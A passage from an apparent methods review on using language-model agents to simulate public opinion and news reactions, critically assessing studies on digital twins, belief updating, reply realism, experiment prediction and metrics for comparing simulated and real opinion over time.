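A researcher has to check agents' initial opinions before testing how those opinions change. An agent that already gives a policy the highest level of support on the scale can't become more supportive, whatever news it reads.

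*Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center in September 2026, compared the answers of *digital twins* with high-quality polls. Each twin is an agent that copies one real person from a profile. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to the study's chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), they also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Elsewhere, the Pew Research Center says that AI-generated samples understate how much the public disagrees.

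Agents can exaggerate the differences between groups and still disagree too little overall if the agents within each group are too alike. In an invented example with two groups of equal size, 65% of young people and 45% of older people support a policy. Among their twins, the figures are 98% and 60%, so the gap between the groups is 38 points instead of 20. Two people picked at random from the whole real population disagree about half the time, but two twins disagree only a third of the time. Support among the young twins is already at 98%, so good news about the policy can hardly raise it, and a researcher might conclude that young people don't care about the news.

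The academic work summarised in the forecasting section found the opposite problem, because its simulated Democrats and Republicans differed too little. No standard correction will work for both cases, so the researcher has to measure the gap for the topic, groups and model in use.

Two tests involving the survey company Verasight show roughly how large such errors can be. In the older one, which FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) summarises, several models missed the real figures for approval of President Trump and for party preference in congressional elections by 4 to 23 percentage points. The average error for major demographic groups was about 8 points, and for Black respondents it reached 15 points on disapproval of Trump. The models also almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did.

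The newer test, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared a digital-twin system called THESEUS with a real poll. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of the poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on party preference, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and feeding them live news didn't help. Verasight has a commercial interest in surveys of real people, but the pattern is plausible. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model's training data contains many answers to that question, whereas a news shock often raises a question that nobody has polled before.

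More information about each person may help. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy divides the twin's score by the person's consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again two weeks later, and their twins match 68% of the answers, the relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. This is fair because a twin can't be expected to match a person's answers better than the person does. But the survey measures standing opinions, so a twin could score well without reacting to news as the person would. However, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which twins still failed to reproduce the views of the people they copied.

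### One reader, one agent

The simplest way to correct agents' wrong initial opinions is to ask real people for theirs and give those opinions to the agents. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, then tested how the agents' opinions changed after reading.

The participants were 391 people in the UK, representative of the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), read three comments from a Reddit debating forum, and rated the statement again. Some participants read mostly supportive comments, some read mostly critical ones, and some read more neutral ones. All participants also ranked the three comments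 by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of before-and-after ratings.

Pohl and colleagues then built an agent for each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, personality test results, familiarity with the topic and real first opinion, along with the same statement and comments. The model predicted the person's second opinion. The table compares these predictions with the real answers.

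| Model | Average difference, person minus agent | Average size of individual error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama showed a statistically significant bias in one direction after a correction for testing six models. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference, but its individual errors were the second largest. An invented example with five people shows how this can happen.

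| Person | Real change | Agent's change | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The agents' average change exactly matches the real one, but the agents were wrong about the only person who changed their mind and predicted changes for two people whose views stayed the same. Predicting that nobody changes would have given an average error of only 0.4. Anyone repeating the study should include that prediction as a baseline, because agents that do worse add no information about individuals beyond the first survey.

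Such errors are harmless if the researcher needs only the average after one step. In a networked simulation, however, missing E's change can alter the rest of the run if E has hundreds of followers.

Finding no significant bias in five models is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The p-value for GPT-5 Mini implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.08 for its average difference, or −0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1. Many news effects are about that size. Pohl and colleagues also found differences within individual topics and sets of comments that cancelled out in the total.

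One such difference involved the wording of the statement. Half the participants saw "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income" and half saw the opposite claim. With responses to both versions scored in the same direction, people's support for a basic income fell by similar amounts after reading, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Support among Gemini's agents fell by 0.54 points when they had seen the supportive statement but by only 0.05 when they had seen the opposing one. Averaged over the two versions, the agents' support fell by about 0.3 points, not far from the human drop of about 0.4. A researcher who used only one wording could have concluded that the agents overreacted or that they barely reacted, depending on which wording it was.

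In all six models, agents also changed their opinions more often than people did, and in smaller steps. People usually kept their first opinion, but when they changed it, they often moved a long way. Most models also placed too many people at neutral and too few at the extremes. The section on acceptance discusses separately whether agents accept news reports too readily.

The agents' rankings of the comments were unrelated to those of the people they represented. The average rank correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. People disagreed with each other about which comment was most convincing, while each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever persona it was given. If agents are also more swayed by the comments they rank highly, which Pohl and colleagues did not test, one well-written post could sway a simulated population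 much more uniformly than a real one.

The personas made little difference. Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic details, the personality results or both from the prompts for three of the models, but kept the first opinions and topic familiarity. With both removed, the average difference went from 0.01 to −0.005 for GPT-5 Mini and from 0.06 to 0.07 for Qwen3-32B. Demographics and personality also barely predicted which real people changed their minds, so they should have had little effect on an accurate agent here. Some models used them anyway. For example, Claude's agents changed differently depending on how agreeable the persona was, although agreeableness made no detectable difference among the participants. Personas might matter more for a more partisan subject, such as immigration.

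First opinions mattered a great deal. When the models had to guess them from the personas, all six produced the wrong distribution, again with too few strong views. Every model's predictions of the second opinions then also differed significantly from the real ones. News-shock simulations usually lack real first opinions too, and researchers often invent them or draw them at random.

Pohl and colleagues warn that the problem may grow over repeated rounds, an effect they call *simulation drift*. Even if a simulation begins with real opinions, the agents start the second round from opinions that the model generated in the first. Suppose 30% of agents begin with strong views, and a tenth of the remaining strong views become milder in each round. After fourteen rounds, only 7% of agents still hold strong views. A control run would reveal this change, but subtracting it wouldn't fully correct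 the estimate, because an agent with mild views may react to the news differently from the strongly opinionated person it was meant to represent. The warning is an inference, since the experiment covered only one change of opinion per topic.

The study's participants also read arguments rather than news, so it is a better test of how agents respond to each other's posts than of how they respond to a news report. The comments were public and may have been in the models' training data, along with other users' replies, which would probably make the agents look more human than they are. On the other hand, the six models are no longer the newest, and within a family, larger models usually made smaller errors. This trend did not hold across families. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

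### Choosing whom to follow

On social media, people also choose whose posts they see next. Proma and colleagues tested this by rerunning an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel, with digital twins in place of its 341 participants. In each of three rounds, a participant rated a statement from 0 to 4, saw other people's ratings and reasons, could revise the rating, and then chose whom to follow. Each twin had its participant's demographic details and personality scores and saw what that participant had seen. Unlike the agents in Pohl and colleagues' study, the twins had to supply their own first opinions.

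The models' first ratings matched the participants' poorly, with a highest correlation of 0.31. The participants' average rating was about 2.25, while the six reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, averaged 1.45. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognising that. A twin that identifies a claim as false poorly represents a person who believes it, and this would distort any simulation of how a false report spreads.

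After seeing other people's ratings, the twins changed their own more than the participants did. Proma and colleagues measure social influence as the correlation between how far a person's first rating was from the others' average and how far the person then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for eleven of the twelve models, ranging from 0.34 to 0.55, and eight of those differences were statistically significant.

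This measure can exaggerate conformity, however. A person's first rating is subtracted in both quantities, so an unusually low first rating raises both even if the person ignores everyone else. An agent that ignored its peers and drew a new random rating from the same distribution would score about 0.63 with four peers whose ratings vary as much as its own, which is higher than any model in the study. The twins saw their first ratings when they revised them, so their second ratings were not independent draws, but Proma and colleagues set the models' randomness high to get varied answers. A control in which the twins rate the statement again without seeing any peers would show how much of the extra conformity is noise.

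The twins were better at choosing whom to follow. The average opinion of the people each twin picked correlated strongly with the average opinion of the people its participant had picked. But real people tend to choose others who agree with them (*homophily*), and most models did this less. The average distance between a participant's own rating and the ratings of those they followed was 0.95 points. The distance was larger for seven of the nine models that could complete this stage, significantly for five of them. News may therefore cross too easily between opposing camps in a simulation where agents pick their own contacts.

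### Replies to real news stories

Both of those experiments measured opinions on a rating scale. A simulation meant to produce realistic public reactions in text should be compared with what readers actually wrote. *Evaluating the Realism of LLM-powered Social Agents* (Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 5,631 news items that five Spanish outlets published in January 2021 and 58,555 real replies from the outlets' websites and X. For every real reply, an agent with an invented profile wrote a synthetic one to the same item. The researchers did this with five open models and compared the real and synthetic replies for hate speech, sentiment and meaning.

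Without further training, the models were poor substitutes for the Spanish public. They produced far too little hate speech, and each had its own bias in sentiment. The researchers had already switched to versions with weaker refusal training where necessary, so outright refusals probably don't explain the shortage. The prompt may explain some of it, because it told agents that they could express emotions "such as enthusiasm, curiosity, doubt, or surprise", a list without anger or contempt. Earlier work on Spanish news had found mostly negative and neutral reactions.

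The researchers then trained the models further on 16,567 pairs of posts and replies, none of them from the test items. This *fine-tuning* helped, though unevenly. Qwen3 gave the most balanced match to real replies. The smaller Mistral model came closest in sentiment and meaning but now produced too much hate speech. The researchers had deliberately included many hateful examples in the training set, which may explain the excess. Fine-tuning also helped in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025), where agents imitated individual X users. For English replies, a score for matching real sentiment rose from 0.39 with prompting to 0.59 with fine-tuning.

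A simulator could match the overall mix of replies but attach the angry ones to the wrong stories. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested this in *Handle with CARE*, using 207 Reddit communities and 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 from 2020. Two Gemini models wrote one comment per post, with or without being told the community's name. Another model labelled the attitude and tone of these comments and of up to five highly rated real ones.

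Adding the community's name to the prompt made both models better at ranking communities by their average attitude, but it helped much less with individual articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude 63% of the time without the name and 62% with it. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro improved somewhat, from 59% to 63%, and the correlation between real and simulated attitudes across posts rose from 0.13 to 0.34. Both models were also too negative about articles that real communities had received neutrally or well.

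A model can get a community's average right by writing gloomy comments for a gloomy forum every time. In a news-shock simulation, the starting opinions would then look right, but the response to any particular event could be wrong.

In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) asked 1,511 people in Serbia how they would react to 56 social media posts about either news and politics or entertainment and lifestyle. For each person, they built 81 agents by combining 27 models with three kinds of persona, then compared each agent's individual reactions with that person's. Across all the possible reactions, the agents were right 70.7% of the time.

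A figure like that needs a baseline. If 70% of real reactions are likes, a program that always answers "like" is right 70% of the time. Bojić and colleagues therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient in a test where the only choices were like and dislike:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correctly predicted likes and dislikes, $FP$ is the number of dislikes predicted as likes, and $FN$ is the number of likes predicted as dislikes. The coefficient is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a program that ignores its input. For example, a hypothetical agent that correctly predicts 56 of 70 likes and 15 of 30 dislikes has an accuracy of 71%, barely better than the 70% from always answering "like", but its coefficient is 0.30.

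The real agents scored 0.29, while a conventional classifier based on weighted word counts scored 0.36. Bojić and colleagues conclude that the agents' success came from the meaning of the text and not from an ability to simulate individuals. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the classifier had learned from examples of people's reactions and the agents had not. Still, a researcher who already has such examples can get better predictions of likes and dislikes from a much cheaper program.

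### Predicting the results of experiments

Models do much better at predicting the average result of an experiment. The main evidence is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as people with varied backgrounds who had seen one version of the material or another, and predicted each effect from the difference between the average answers for the two versions.

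The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on a slightly different set of effects, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cut-off, so recall of published results can't explain the success. The model was GPT-4, which is now very old.

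These results don't contradict those of Pohl and colleagues. Averaging over many simulated people cancels errors that point in different directions, as in the example with five people. Subtracting one condition from the other removes errors common to both, as with a control run, so the predicted difference can still be accurate even if the initial opinions are wrong.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. A researcher with a set of past experiments can estimate how much the model usually exaggerates and correct for it. If past predictions were twice the real effects, a predicted change of −0.10 becomes −0.05. If participants in those experiments had to read the material but only a fifth of the public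 will see the news, the expected change in the population is −0.01. This adjustment for exposure applies only if the simulation gave the news to every agent.

The *Nature* study also covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments against each other. Correlations were lower for these effects but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The megastudy results are probably the closer guide for a press office choosing between several versions of a statement, because the versions are likely to differ less from each other than unrelated experiments do.

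Results are similar for field experiments. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), LLMs predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments with 78% accuracy, but they were less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity or social norms.

Predicting who will react is harder than predicting the average reaction. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the average difference that a treatment makes, and an interaction is a difference in that effect between groups or conditions, as when a news report angers one party's voters and pleases the other's. Researchers often use agents to study such differences, but the evidence that agents can predict them is much weaker than the evidence for averages.

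Training on human experiments may narrow the gap. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). In studies the models had never seen, their best model's answers were 36% closer to the real distribution. The experiments in all this work measure an immediate response, usually to a single piece of material. They don't cover the influence of neighbours' posts or what happens over the following days. Checking those requires the comparisons with real opinion over time in the next section.

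### A pilot with real readers

A researcher can run a small version of these tests before paying for a full simulation. One group of people reads the news item, another reads the placebo, and both give their opinions before and after reading. The researcher then builds an agent for each person, gives it that person's initial opinion, and shows it the text that person read.

The number of people needed depends on the question. If individual changes on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, the researcher needs about 530 people in each group to estimate the average effect of the news to within ±0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1. With 200 readers, the margin of error on the average effect is too wide to judge most news items, but the share of people who don't change their minds is accurate to within about seven percentage points, so the researcher can still tell that a population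 of agents is unrealistic if nearly all of them react.

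## Comparing the simulated population with real opinion over time

A pilot with real readers covers only the first reaction to a news item. To check whether a simulated population also matches real opinion over the following days or months, the researcher needs a record of real opinion for that period. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) counts simulation over time as an unsolved problem, partly because language models are weak at modelling how each point in a series depends on the earlier ones.

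### Polls, interrupted surveys and panels

The most common record of opinion over time is a repeated poll, in which a pollster asks a new sample the same question every week or month. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.4 points, so one poll before an event and one after can't detect a shift of two points. Sampling error also limits how well any simulation can score. Even a simulation that matched true opinion exactly would differ from a poll of 1,000 people by about 1.3 points on average.

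How often a poll is run matters as much as its sample size. The advertising experiment in the previous section used interviews with about 1,000 voters a day, so it could show that the effects faded so soon. A monthly poll might not have detected them.

When an event happens while a survey is in the field, researchers can compare people interviewed just before it with those interviewed just after, which comes close to a natural experiment. The two groups may still differ, because people who answer late in a survey tend to be harder to reach, and the event itself can change who agrees to an interview. Researchers can check for such differences by comparing the groups' ages, education and past votes, and by repeating the analysis around a date when nothing happened. The survey also tracks opinion only until fieldwork ends, often within days of the event.

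A panel interviews the same people repeatedly, so it can show how many of them changed their minds, even if opposite changes cancel out in the average. Panels are slow, however. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* uses the Americans' Changing Lives study, which has followed a national sample since 1986, but its interviews are years apart, too far apart to track reactions to a protest. Panels also lose members over time, and people who expect another interview may follow the news more closely than they otherwise would.

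### When different people speak

Social-media posts are cheaper to collect than surveys, and researchers can score them hourly, but they come only from people who chose to post. Suppose a town has equal numbers of supporters and opponents of an asylum centre, with attitudes of +0.5 and −0.5. On an ordinary day, 20 people from each side post about it, and the average score is 0. After a protest, 20 supporters and 80 opponents post, and the average falls to −0.30, although nobody has changed their mind.

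A simulator with a fixed set of agents who all post every day can't reproduce this. Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026) built one that can, described in *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems*. At each step, their program predicts how many users will post, draws that many from a pool, and then has the model write their posts. It doesn't track the opinions of silent users, because no one could check them against the data.

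They tested the program on events from Chinese social media. To compare the mix of attitudes in simulated and real posts, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Giving the program a list of who had really posted at each step cut the average divergence from 1.10 to 0.71. This suggests that predicting who will speak is a large part of the problem, though it doesn't measure how far real averages move when the speakers change. Simulators that receive the real list of participants, as several earlier ones did, therefore have an easier task than forecasting.

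The program's main results have a milder form of the same advantage, because the pool contained people from the event's own records. With a general pool of 15,992 user profiles, the average divergence rose from 1.03 to 1.58, the same as for an earlier simulator that had the real list of participants.

A researcher who has only real posts to compare with should at least compare them with the agents' posts, leaving out the opinions of agents who stayed silent. Another option is to follow the same users throughout. Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, did this for tweets about COVID-19 and the 2020 US election. They kept only users who were active both in the first 70% of the period, which they used to build the agents, and in the last 30%, which they used for testing. This excludes newcomers, but people who tweet about an election for weeks aren't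 typical voters. The study also inferred opinions from whether the tweets' tone was positive or negative, so an angry defence of vaccination could count as opposition to it, which Berjawi and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Measuring the distance between two curves

Once there is a real series, the researcher has to decide what counts as a good match. Let $x_t$ be the real average attitude at step $t$ and $y_t$ the simulated one, over $T$ steps. The simplest measure is the average absolute error:

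$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x_t-y_t|$$

Mou and colleagues popularised two other measures with their 2024 simulator, HiSim. The *error in the mean* compares how far average opinion is from neutral in the simulation and in reality. The *error in the spread* compares the standard deviations of individual attitudes. They calculate both errors at each step and then average them over time. Errors can cancel out if opinions are averaged over time before they are subtracted. For example, a simulation that is 0.2 too high for one week and 0.2 too low for the next has the right average for the fortnight, but its average absolute error is 0.2.

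Correlation measures whether the two curves rise and fall together, and ignores their level and size. *Dynamic time warping* goes further and forgives errors in timing. It pairs every step of one series with at least one step of the other, keeps both in order, and adds up the differences for the cheapest pairing. The program builds the total step by step:

$$D(i,j)=|x_i-y_j|+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

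The warping distance is the final value, $D(T,T)$. The *Fréchet distance* uses the same kind of pairing, but its value is the largest single gap instead of the sum, and the pairing is chosen to minimize that gap.

These measures can disagree completely. In the invented example below, real opinion moves from 0 to 1 at the third step, giving the series 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.

| Simulated series | Average absolute error | Correlation | Warping distance | Fréchet distance |
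|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 (two steps late) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (half the size) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 (fades at once) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (no reaction) | 0.67 | undefined | 4 | 1 |

The first simulation reacts two steps late, yet its warping distance is 0. Warping pairs the two real 0s with the four simulated 0s, and the four real 1s with the two simulated 1s, so no difference remains. If each step is a day and a vote takes place on the fourth day, simulated opinion on the day of the vote is 0 when real opinion is 1. Researchers can reduce the problem by limiting how many steps apart two paired values may be. With a limit of one step, the warping distance rises from 0 to 1.

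The Fréchet distance is the same for a reaction that vanishes after one step as for no reaction at all, and the average absolute error can't distinguish the late reaction from the weak one. For a news shock, it therefore makes sense to report the average absolute error together with the errors in the peak's size and timing, both in plain units. Warping distances are also hard to compare between papers, because some researchers report the sum of the differences while others divide that sum by the length of the pairing, and because attitude scales differ.

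### Forecasts that a simulation should beat

An error of 0.33 also needs a baseline. The *no-change* forecast from the previous section works here too. It leaves opinion at its level just before the event, which gives an error of 0.67 in the example. A skill score expresses the improvement:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{error of the simulation}}{\text{error of the simple forecast}}$$

The late simulation has a skill score of 0.5. A score of 0 would mean it was no better than assuming no change, and a negative score would mean it was worse.

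A *last-value* forecast repeats the latest real figure at every step. In the example it is wrong only at the third step, so its average error over the five steps it can forecast is 0.2, lower than that of either the late simulation or the weak one. However, it uses real data from after the event, so the comparison is fair only for a simulator that also receives the latest real figure at each step.

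A *trend* forecast extends the movement in opinion from before the news. Suppose support for a policy has been rising by one percentage point a week and stands at 50% when the news breaks. Over the next four weeks it rises to 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%. A simulation predicts 52%, 53%, 54% and 55%. Its average error is one point, which beats the no-change forecast's 2.5 points but not the trend forecast's zero. The news made no visible difference, and the simulation wrongly added a point for it.

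Another useful comparison is with the simulation's own control run, which leaves out the news. If the control run follows real opinion just as closely, the news contributed nothing to the match. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison by removing one important outside statement from each event. With the statement, the simulation got the most common attitude right on 66% of the days they scored, averaged over three models. This fell to 43% without the statement and to 36% when they replaced it with one taking the opposite side.

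Published studies often compare language-model agents only with older opinion formulas, which can do worse than a forecast of no change. Berjawi and colleagues report average absolute errors per user of 0.150 and 0.121 for their agents on two datasets, about half those of the best formula (0.309 and 0.312). They don't report a no-change forecast, although their tests should contain one. With a confidence bound of 0, both of their bounded-confidence formulas leave every opinion at its starting value, so the two should have the same error, but the reported errors for the election data are 0.371 and 0.450. Some part of the calculation must differ from the printed formulas, and it is unclear which figure, if either, is the error of a no-change forecast. Berjawi and colleagues also chose every method's settings using results from the test period, which makes all the errors look somewhat too small.

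### HiSim: tuning on one event and testing on the next

In 2024 HiSim set a pattern that later studies still follow. Mou and colleagues collected tweets from three movements and chose two events or phases from each, with 1,000 users per event. The #MeToo events were the actress Alyssa Milano's call in October 2017 and the Golden Globes protest the following January. The abortion rights events were the leak of the US Supreme Court's draft opinion and the final ruling seven weeks later. The Black Lives Matter phases were the first and second weeks after the murder of George Floyd. Each simulation covered about a week in 14 steps. GPT-3.5 simulated 300 influential or active users, and a formula determined the opinions of the other 700.

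The formulas' settings were tuned on the first event of each movement and tested on the second. This is much better than tuning and testing on the same data, but it is still a mild test because the second event in a movement resembles the first. In the Black Lives Matter case, the second event is just the following week.

Mou and colleagues combined the language model with each of five formulas and compared each combination with the formula alone on the three movements, making 15 comparisons. In all 15, the combination had a higher correlation with real opinion and a smaller warping distance. The largest gains came where the formula alone had moved in the wrong direction. For #MeToo, adding the language model raised one formula's correlation from −0.47 to 0.61.

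The results for the level of opinion were weaker, as adding the language model increased the error in the mean in eight of the 15 comparisons. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to take clear positions, which made the simulated population too supportive of the movements. Whether HiSim looks like a consistent improvement or a mixed one therefore depends on the measure used.

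Only the language-model agents received the news, so the comparison can't show whether they used it better than a formula would have. The correlations are also uncertain. One of HiSim's best, 0.72, would have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.9 if its 14 points were independent, but successive averages of the same population are not. To save money, the researchers generated the influential users' posts once and reused them in repeated runs, so those runs don't show how much the language model's output varies. *SocioVerse2* (2026) repeats the comparison between purely rule-based and mixed populations as a check to make before using a simulator for policy or forecasting.

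### Accuracy when almost nobody disagrees

In HiSim's most impressive result, agents given a real user's situation matched that user's stance on #MeToo 97% of the time, but their F1 score was only 0.34. This score is the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for support, neutrality and opposition. The F1 score for a stance is high only if the agents find most of the users who hold it and rarely assign it to anyone else.

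This is because 2,166 of the 2,214 test examples were supportive, 33 were neutral and 15 were opposed. A program that always answered "support" would have been right 97.8% of the time, slightly more often than the agents, with an F1 score of 0.33. It would also have been more accurate than the agents on the other two movements.

This happened again when the agents had to choose between writing a new post and retweeting. For #MeToo, they were right 73% of the time, but 81% of the real actions were retweets. For abortion rights, the figures were 67% and 94%. Mou and colleagues conclude that the agents distinguish well between people who write and people who retweet, but a program that always retweeted would have been more accurate in all three movements.

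Accuracy over all users is a poor measure of how well a simulation predicts changes of opinion, because most people don't change. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues simulated about 1,000 users in each of three debates, about COVID-19 vaccines, the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. They note that accuracy over all users is typically 80% to 90%, which a model can achieve by leaving everyone's stance unchanged. They therefore scored only the users whose stance changed in reality. On these users, the five language models were 34% to 46% accurate, compared with 33% for random updates. A conventional formula was 34% to 41% accurate, and did better than the language model in five of the 15 combinations of model and debate.

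Scoring only the users who changed stance has the opposite weakness. With three possible stances, a program that always moved a user to one of the other two at random would be right about half the time on this test, more often than any of the models. It would also be wrong about every user who did not change. A fair report needs to give both how many of the real changes the simulation predicted correctly and how many users it moved who had not changed.

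### ES-MAS: five years of relations with China

*Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator*, from June 2026, covers a far longer period than HiSim. Its system, ES-MAS, ran 100 agents through the 20 quarters of the CURE dataset, from 2021 to 2025. ES-MAS's error in the mean was 0.58 on a scale from −10 to 10. The next-best system, the fake-news simulator from the opening section, had an error of 1.50, and HiSim had an error of 1.89.

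The section on delivering the news compared versions of the system without discussion. The table adds versions that keep the discussion but have some or all of the news removed. Lower figures are better in every column.

| What the agents had | Error in the mean | Error in the spread | Warping distance | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major events, daily news and discussion | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2.44 | 1.62 |
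| Major events and daily news | 0.92 | 1.16 | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| Major events and discussion | 1.10 | 0.97 | 4.23 | 2.53 |
| Daily news and discussion | 1.24 | 1.37 | 5.23 | 2.87 |
| Discussion only | 1.50 | 0.80 | 6.18 | 2.07 |

The full system is best on all four measures, and the errors in the mean support the builders' view that major events set the overall course of opinion. The last row, for agents that received no news, is harder to explain. These agents had nearly the right spread of opinion and a better Fréchet distance than any version missing one of the three parts. If the news explained the match with real opinion, the version without it should have been the worst on every measure. The paper gives one figure for each version, without a confidence interval, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

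The results for different population sizes make chance seem a more likely explanation. The table shows the error in the mean for ES-MAS and the fake-news simulator.

| Agents | ES-MAS | Fake-news simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.84 | 1.37 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.50 |
| 200 | 1.50 | 6.01 |
| 500 | 1.33 | 6.32 |

A larger sample of agents should normally give a steadier average. Here the error rises, falls, more than doubles and falls again as the number of agents grows. The builders suggest that more than 100 agents produce complicated interactions and more polarised opinions, which may be true but doesn't explain why 50 agents did worse than 25. The headline comparison uses 100 agents, the size at which ES-MAS happened to do best. With 200 agents, its error matched that of the fake-news simulator with 100. Several runs at each size would show whether 0.58 is typical or due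 to chance.

The real series is a more serious problem, because Tsinghua University's index scores how well two governments get on, and public opinion can move differently. A summit may improve relations within weeks while most Americans never hear of it. The agents also read a list of major events, such as tariffs and summits, that directly affect the relations the index scores. A model could therefore follow the index by judging whether each headline is good or bad for relations, without knowing anything about the American public. ES-MAS may be a reasonable way to turn news into an index of diplomatic relations, but this comparison doesn't test whether it simulates public attitudes. Sukiennik and colleagues, whose simulation covers the same subject, used Pew surveys of the public.

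Leakage from the training data is a further concern. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, according to OpenAI. Eleven of the 20 quarters, with 115 of the 258 major events, came before that date. The other nine quarters could be a cleaner test, but the paper reports errors only for the whole period. Anyone with the simulated and real series could quickly calculate the error before and after the cutoff.

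The researchers also started the agents at five different average attitudes, from −7.6 to 7, and found a consistent trend each time. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the model's interpretation of each quarter's news outweighs the opinions the agents are given. People who began by liking China would probably interpret five years of disputes differently from people who began by detesting it. The study also doesn't include a baseline that stays constant at the starting value, so it is unclear how much of the series was hard to predict.

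### The Italian election of 2022

*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) checks a simulation against several kinds of real behaviour and reports its failures. The researchers gave 100 agents the political camps and activity levels of real Twitter users from the Italian election campaign. Over 21 simulated days, the agents discussed immigration, nuclear energy, civil rights and a benefit for people on low incomes. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each of the eight combinations of two language models, two starting networks and two ways of choosing which posts an agent sees.

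They first measured how often agents replied to members of their own camp and compared this with the real tweets. For the smaller model with the default feed, the median correlation was 0.85. Each correlation rests on only four numbers, one for each political camp, so it has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. About 91% of the correlations for replies within a camp were not significant. Replies between camps provide twelve numbers, and their median correlations were lower, between 0.17 and 0.4. For hostile language, 97% to 98% of the correlations were not significant.

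With so few points, both a high correlation and a lack of significance are only weak evidence of whether the simulation succeeded. The comparison would also benefit from a baseline in which agents reply to each other at random. The share of replies within a camp would then roughly equal the camp's share of the population, which the researchers had copied from the real data, so even random replies might correlate with the real ones.

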